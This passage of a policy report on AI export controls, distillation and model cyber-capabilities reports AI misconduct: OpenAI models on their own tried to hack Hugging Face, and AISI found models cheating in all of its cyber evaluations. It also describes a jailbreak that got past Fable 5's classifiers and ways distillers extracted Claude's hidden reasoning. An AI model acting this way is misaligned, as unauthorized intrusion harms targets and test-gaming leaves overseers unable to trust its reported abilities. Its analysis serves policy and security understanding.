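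In December, four days after President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, Sacks himself said of China, "They're rejecting our chips." He said that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation" but the Chinese government had realized this, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). China was also considering up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers.

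In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, similarly concluded that the H200 policy "does not appear to be altering China's push to indigenize its AI stack". They cited reports that Beijing let some companies import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum share of Chinese ones. They expected China to use H200s as a "temporary bridge" while its own production grew.

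Tang and Tran, unlike Sacks, stressed what the sales would give China in the meantime. They cited an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. The United States would supply a great deal of compute but do little to make China dependent on American chips in the long term.

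Tang and Tran wrote in February, before any large shipments, so they were judging Beijing's stance and not the results of sales. Later events mostly support their view. By 11 May, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in August Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales, The Korea Times reported. By November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

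Beijing decides when to refuse an offer of chips. It can let chips in when its developers are short of them and keep them out when Huawei needs customers. This weakens a possible argument for sales, that an offer China refuses does little harm because China gains no compute from it. In a January 2026 post quoted by The Korea Times, Amodei wrote that China would build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that sales would give it "a big boost" during the years this took.

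Language models make Sacks's bet riskier, because Chinese companies or the state could use the compute sold in the meantime to train and run hacking agents. Patel asked Huang how building Chinese models on American technology would stop China from using those models for Mythos-class attacks. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said.

### Retaliation, lost sales and faster substitution

Paul Triolo, a fellow at the Asia Society and a partner in a consultancy, thinks the controls have done more harm than good. The greatest harm he describes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* involves rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Since 4 April 2025, China has required licences to export seven of them and the magnets that contain them. Triolo writes that every American missile guidance system contains such magnets, that China is unlikely ever to license them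 for American military use, and that finding other suppliers will take years. If he is right, controls aimed at the Chinese military could also slow American arms production.

It is hard to say how far the chip controls caused this. China announced the April licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which were the more immediate provocation. The October expansion fits Triolo's account better because it came soon after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, though that rule wasn't specifically about chips. Under a truce announced on 1 November 2025, China agreed to suspend its rare-earth restrictions in return for lower tariffs. The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, an opinion piece in favour of the controls, points out that the United States made no concessions on its most advanced chips.

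China may still retaliate. Its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, according to The Vanguard USA. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that Congress could reduce the danger by writing controls into law, because a president could then tell Xi Jinping that he had no control over the matter.

The objection that lost sales will leave American companies with less to spend on research is weaker, at least for Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue roughly doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, CBS News reported, with almost none of it from licensed sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, replied that other customers were waiting for the chips and total revenue wouldn't suffer,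 according to The Vanguard USA. American makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed, because China is one of their main markets. Triolo cites a 2024 study by the New York Federal Reserve that found significant costs for the companies whose technology the controls are meant to protect.

Triolo also blames the controls for speeding up China's own chip industry. A Chinese factory that can't buy American machines has to try Chinese ones, which helps their makers improve until they can compete abroad. Rhodium Group agrees in *Back to the Future* that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but doubts that renewed sales will keep China dependent on American technology. The controls may have pushed China into a programme that it won't now abandon. If so, Triolo's argument counts more against the 2022 decision than in favour of selling chips today.

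Triolo complains that the government never compared the costs and benefits of the 2022 rule, and he saw no evidence that any military had gained a decisive new ability from an advanced generative model. He was writing in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If hacking agents are as useful as the advocates believe, the possible benefit of the controls is larger than he allowed, while the costs he lists are the same. He would keep some controls but move the limit as technology advances, treating only Nvidia's newest generations as cutting-edge. Even Blackwell would apparently fall below that limit.

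### Whether chips still give the United States leverage

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published in April by the London think tank Chatham House, disputes the advocates' more modest claim that the controls buy the United States time. It argues that controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling and partly because developers increasingly improve models through better methods instead of more compute, as DeepSeek did with its use of memory and synthetic training data. It also argues that countries now compete to spread AI through their economies, for which smaller models often suffice.

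The point about methods is the most important of these, and it depends on how language models work. Chatham House accepts that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' compute. Amodei's reply about cheaper methods applies here too, and DeepSeek's lag of some months is what one would expect if the controls delayed progress without stopping it. The argument about spreading AI through the economy has little to do with hacking, which doesn't depend on wide adoption.

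Instead of relying on chips alone, Chatham House proposes several layers of control:

- limits on the compute available for training powerful models
- rules on who may use finished models, for which queries and at what scale
- identity checks on customers who reach frontier systems through the cloud

An adversary would have to get around all of them, which is harder than getting around one. Allies would need to apply the same rules, or customers would go wherever the rules were weakest.

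Much of this would add to the chip controls without replacing them. The United States can limit the compute available for training in China only if it has some control over the chips, and cloud checks work only in data centres that it or its allies can regulate. The November 2026 rule already restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Rules on using finished models would cover models that developers keep on their own computers, but a hacker who has downloaded an open-weight model could ignore the rules.

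Tang and Tran raise a different problem, which is that using this leverage may make it run out sooner. Each new condition on American chips gives China another reason to rely on its own, so controls may "compress the period of interdependence" they depend on. How much this matters depends on when the danger is greatest. Patel spoke of "a few critical years" in which models become able to carry out cyberattacks but China can't yet make enough chips. If he is right, it may be worth using up the leverage now, but if the contest lasts for decades, the United States may later want leverage it no longer has.

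## The argument for controlling models instead of chips

The main attraction of controlling finished models instead of chips is that a company running a language model on its own machines can see every request, while a chip seller can't see what its customers compute. A developer could turn away Chinese military users, refuse to help anyone break into a network and still answer a hospital's questions.

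Controls on models could cover who may use a model, which requests it answers, or who may hold a copy of its weights. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that the "decisive moment" for regulation is now the release of a finished model. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), from the University of Surrey in Britain, describe how American export law moved from chips to weights and then to the use of models. They criticize that last step, which the United States first took in June 2026.

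### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Users sometimes find a wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets past such safeguards.

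Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes.

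Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, China already had everything that blocking this particular jailbreak withheld. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so officials could reasonably worry about what a better jailbreak would release. Anthropic itself thinks nobody can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

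On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

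### Whether a Chinese group had used Mythos

Officials publicly explained the order as a response to a risk. David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused its request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited the danger that the models could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick also referred to "diversion risks" when he ended the controls.

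The claim that a Chinese group had already used the model comes from the news site Semafor. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed person who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He couldn't establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House learned of it. Nolan's summary of the article added that officials suspected the group of using the jailbreak Amazon had found, a claim that isn't in the article. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

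This evidence is thin. The dispute also ended with a new classifier, which fits the jailbreak explanation somewhat better, since a classifier would fix a jailbreak but wouldn't recover anything a Chinese group had already taken. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the cases the company had investigated. That counts against Semafor's source too, though Anthropic could report only what it had detected.

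### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated using software on a remote computer as not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

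Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order, that giving a foreign company access to a model might amount to handing over the technology if the company can copy the model's abilities by collecting enough answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from them. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

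Other arrangements have since made the legal question less pressing. An executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary pre-release cooperation between developers and the government. Mayer Brown describes another developer that, at the government's request, first offered its new models only to a small group of partners whose names the government knew. Such controls are quicker to set up than a licensing system and probably less disruptive, but they depend on each developer's willingness to cooperate.

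### A control that also hit allies

The June order mainly cut off people outside China. It had little effect on ordinary users in China, where Anthropic already prohibited its products. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. A former French prime minister compared the models to infrastructure that another country can unplug.

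Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this matters for security because defenders need capable models too. Organisations that lose access still face attackers who have their own models or have found a way to keep using American ones. They compare frontier models to satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, even though the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries that depend on American models to look for alternatives too.

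Many of those alternatives are Chinese. A writer for the think tank CEPA argues that the order made open-weight models more attractive, because no government can switch them off. If customers move, Chinese developers will gain some of the revenue that Anthropic says they lack. A badly designed model control could therefore help the companies that the chip controls are meant to slow. A narrower rule, with exemptions for allies from the start, would avoid much of this harm, but the United States would then have to trust allied companies to keep out Chinese users, including those with false identities.

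### How developers copy a model from its answers

False identities are already a large problem for Anthropic. Chinese developers can get around its ban by buying access to its Claude models indirectly, and they use the answers for distillation. In outline, they do this in four steps:

1. The developer pays a proxy service, which resells American models through thousands of accounts opened with false names or stolen payment details. When Anthropic closes an account, the service replaces it.
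2. The developer sends Claude, the "teacher", a great many tasks of the kind it wants its own model to learn, such as repairing software.
3. It saves the answers and, if possible, the reasoning that led to them. An answer shows the student model where to end up, while the reasoning shows it how to get there.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the saved text token by token, as in ordinary training.

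A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to produce more like those that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way.

Anthropic tries to protect Claude's reasoning by sending customers a coded reference to it instead of the full text. According to the company's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into words. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

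Anthropic's first report, in February 2026, described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used in campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic was describing much larger campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
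| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | More than 12.1 million |

Closing accounts doesn't seem to have stopped Alibaba. In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If both counts are complete, more than 120 million followed in the next eight weeks. Anthropic may have become better at recognising Alibaba's traffic, but it also reports that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

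Anthropic says that some of the exchanges began with customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek who thought they were using a Chinese model. It says the two companies passed these customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers and saved at least some of them for training. Anthropic believes that one of the customers was probably affiliated with the PLA and was analysing surveillance footage. If so, its ban on Chinese customers failed to keep out a military user who wasn't trying to get around it.

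### What the accused companies and China have said

None of the three companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. PC Gamer reports that China's embassy in Washington dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander".

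Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. The company objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use. That defence makes its objection look less principled, but does not affect whether distillation spreads hacking skills.

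OpenAI and three American security agencies have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies in September 2026. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The six included all four companies in the table. The agencies don't compete with Alibaba, so their warning deserves more weight than a rival's complaint, although they may have relied partly on information from the American developers.

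### How much ability passes to the student

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student model learned. CyberScoop reports that the three agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more cautious in April, writing that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

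In the claim that matters most for hacking, Anthropic says its own experiments show that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also says a student model can become more useful for cyberattacks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about them. This is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same reasoning and programming skills as repairing one. But Anthropic published no figures with the claim. A convincing test would train two copies of one model, only one of them on Claude's answers, and compare how well they hack.

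The Chinese models give indirect evidence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading closed models at hacking. The exchanges Moonshot had collected by then hadn't closed the gap, though the model might have been worse without them. Moonshot collected some of them too late to use in Kimi K3.

Restricting access may therefore give some protection, because a developer can't learn directly from a model it can't query. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the versions it withheld from the public. But a developer may still make progress by learning from weaker public models, and Anthropic told the senators that Alibaba's campaign could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. The protection also lasts only until the company releases a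 comparable model to everyone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

### How many chips distillation takes

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic is only partly right to say that distillation needs chips and so strengthens the case for controlling them.

Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges supplied 2,000 tokens of useful text, or about 3 × 10^11 tokens in all. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that text once would take:

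6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. A thousand H200 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish in a little over five days. Longer exchanges, a larger student or repeated practice on tasks would require more compute, but even ten times as much would be well within the means of a large Chinese company. Claude also writes the answers on Anthropic's computers, so the distiller benefits from American chips without importing or renting any.

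The student has to be a capable model before distillation begins, and chip controls have more effect on that earlier stage. Training the model in this example from scratch would occupy the same thousand chips for more than eight months. A developer could avoid that by starting from an open-weight model, but would then depend on what others had published.

Chip controls and limits on access therefore reinforce each other, though not equally at every stage. A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese developers to build a strong student model, and better checks on accounts make it harder to train it on American models' outputs. If the government relied on chip controls alone, distillation would let Chinese developers recover part of the lost time cheaply, but if it controlled only American models, China could buy the chips to train its own. Anthropic wants both kinds of control, and in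 its June letter it asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip controls, penalise companies that distil without permission and make it easier for American developers to share information about them.

### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities without having to train it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the best open-weight models are about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Copying that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little more than two hours. Barnett adds that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

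Stolen weights would also lack many of the safeguards. The classifiers that guard Fable 5 are separate programs, so a thief who took only the main model's weights would have something close to Mythos 5. Preventing this depends on the company's own security. The company can reduce the number of people and machines with access to the weights and limit how fast data leaves its network. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. A licence requirement such as the 2025 control on weights could stop a company from sending them abroad, but it wouldn't prevent theft.

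Access controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Barnett points out that if a government ordered everyone to delete the files, nobody could verify that they had. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with American limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because people could copy and share it at almost no cost. The comparison fits open-weight models well but Mythos 5 less well, because Anthropic keeps that model's weights on computers it controls.

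The United States also cannot directly control what Chinese developers publish. Beijing could restrict future releases, but it couldn't recall models already in circulation. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might impose restrictions if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A Chinese company could also distil an American model and publish the resulting model's weights. Anyone who downloaded them would then have some of the American model's abilities, regardless of any access controls.

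For this reason Barnett prefers to act before a dangerous model exists. Large training runs need thousands of chips in a few places, which governments can find and monitor, whereas a published model can run on small groups of chips almost anywhere. He is writing about a worldwide agreement to restrain AI development, which China would have to join, not about keeping China behind the United States. But his reasoning also supports keeping some control over chips in that narrower dispute. Controls on finished models can protect what American companies have built, but they can't prevent a Chinese company from training and publishing its own model.

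## What language models can now do in cyberattacks

Each of these arguments depends on how well language models can hack. The best public evidence comes from two government bodies that test the models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which administers the chip export controls. That could bias CAISI's findings, but AISI tested some of the same Chinese models and got similar results.

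### From advising hackers to working alone

An intrusion has roughly five stages. Attackers choose and research a target, look for a flaw in its defences, and use the flaw to get into one machine. They then move through the network, gaining control of more machines and accounts, until they can take the data they want. This can take dozens of steps, and an agent working alone has to detect when a step fails and try something else.

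In 2023, models mostly gave advice. A hacker could ask a chatbot to explain some code or draft a deceptive email, but had to do the hacking themselves. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts models' success rate that year at under 9 per cent on apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning those suited to someone with one to three years' experience. By 2025 the rate was about 50 per cent, and a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

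AISI also estimates the longest tasks that models can complete alone with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

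| Stage | How models could help in 2023 | What models had done alone in tests by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Summarise public information | Explored an unfamiliar network, though the testers chose the target |
| Finding flaws | Explain code and published flaws | Found previously unknown flaws in software |
| Getting in | Draft deceptive emails and short scripts | Turned known flaws into working attacks, but with little evidence on entering a hardened company network from outside |
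| Moving through the network | Answer a hacker's questions | Took over both a weakly defended and a hardened network, with nobody defending either |
| Taking data | Translate and sort stolen documents | Gained control of research machines, without having to remove data unnoticed |

Models have improved quickly at the middle stages of an attack. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. In a separate test, it found two previously unreported flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported a score of 57 per cent on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview, though OpenAI and CAISI may have run the test differently.

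ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and the patch that fixes it, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can find flaws on its own. The security company Irregular ran a harder test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" class. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 14 to 17 per cent on the three lower levels.

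Irregular also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including recovering from failures. Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the same test, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

### The Last Ones, a weakly defended network

Tests of separate skills can't show whether a model can combine them. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Its designers planted a 32-step path from reconnaissance to full control, and estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to follow it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

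In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the path, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps is a better measure of progress because it also counts partial success.

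Mythos Preview failed on a different range, Cooling Tower, which includes systems like those that control industrial machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

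AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, so it built a harder range.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy test range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines run software that detects and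 blocks suspicious activity. The designers did not plant an attack path for the model to find, and told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model that failed a fifth of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in every 15 sets. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is far too large to be luck.

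| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It matters more than the cost because defenders can't prepare for a newly invented method by studying old attacks.

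The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. No person or AI system was watching the network or responding to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates issued since September.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy therefore provides much more evidence about how well models move through a hardened network than about whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

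Even so, the result comes close to one of the two definitions that OpenAI uses for its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical". A model meets this definition if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. Zero Energy was a hardened target and the goal was general, but because of the setup error, the models didn't have to carry out the start of the attack.

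AISI thinks its results probably understate what the models can do. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could all improve the results. A state's hacking group would have people to build that software and guide the model, but AISI didn't measure how much the models would help such a group.

### Defenders, stealth and real networks

The Last Ones does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm, so the model can try one method after another, however easy to detect, until something works. In a real company, an alarm might lead someone to disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, and the attacker would lose everything gained so far.

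A small chance of detection at each step adds up. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who stops the attack. The chance of finishing is then:

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

An agent that always succeeded on the undefended range would succeed about one time in five here. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a careful agent could lower it by taking fewer risks. But a model can score perfectly on these ranges without being careful, so the scores don't show whether it is. One set of 22 challenges from Irregular includes tests of some forms of evasion, and Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But these are short, separate tasks, and solving them is easier than staying hidden through a whole intrusion.

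Stealth matters most for espionage, because spies usually want to stay in a network for months and read what arrives. An extortionist who locks a company's files needs to stay hidden only until they are locked. Speed can also make up for some lack of stealth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would give a security team about 15 hours to notice and respond, but its fastest run would fit into one night.

An incident in July 2026 gives a little evidence about how well defenders can stop a live attack. OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack, but only with real effort and the help of open-weight models. A technology company that can quickly deploy its own AI is probably better defended than most targets.

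Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that can make them harder or easier to attack. Most companies now use cloud services to check who is logging in, which the models didn't have to deal with. Many also have old machines that nobody has updated and employees who can be tricked, both of which Zero Energy lacked. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also warned that some British company networks could be vulnerable, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

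Scores in general can also be misleading. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut the designers overlooked may get credit for a skill it didn't use, so testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

### How well Chinese models hack

Chinese models have followed the same course, some months behind. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the model that prompted Amodei's first essay on export controls. It solved 17 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. By November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking could solve 40 per cent, according to CAISI, compared with 74 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51 per cent and Claude Opus 4, then about six months old, scored 67 per cent.

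In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a sample of 285 difficult hacking challenges. It estimated that the model would solve 32 per cent of the full set, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 46 per cent for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, scored 39 per cent.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was the first Chinese model reported to complete The Last Ones. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did so in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. AISI had said the same of Mythos Preview three months earlier.

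Kimi K3 did much worse at writing attacks on software. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, and gives credit for each stage towards a full attack. Kimi K3 earned 32 per cent of the credit but never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Partial credit can therefore make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is. The best American models reached the last stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

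Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused when CAISI presented the development of an attack as a technical task. Safeguards inside a published model offer little protection because users can remove them.

Moonshot tried another approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks on which the model practised. In the company's "internal cyber benchmark", a model finds and exploits flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored only 33 per cent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi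 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

The measures lowered the model's score by about a tenth, while the improvement since its predecessor was five times as large as that drop. Most of the gain therefore remained after Moonshot removed the cyber material, and it probably came from better general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This fits Anthropic's claim that a model can become better at hacking without learning much about it directly. Since Moonshot has published the weights, others can train the model on the missing material.

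### How many months behind

Researchers measure how many months a Chinese model trails American ones by finding the earliest American model that did as well on the same test and counting the time between their release dates. Most studies compare open-weight models with closed ones instead, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most careful estimate of the gap in hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. CAISI separately matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which also gives a gap of four months.

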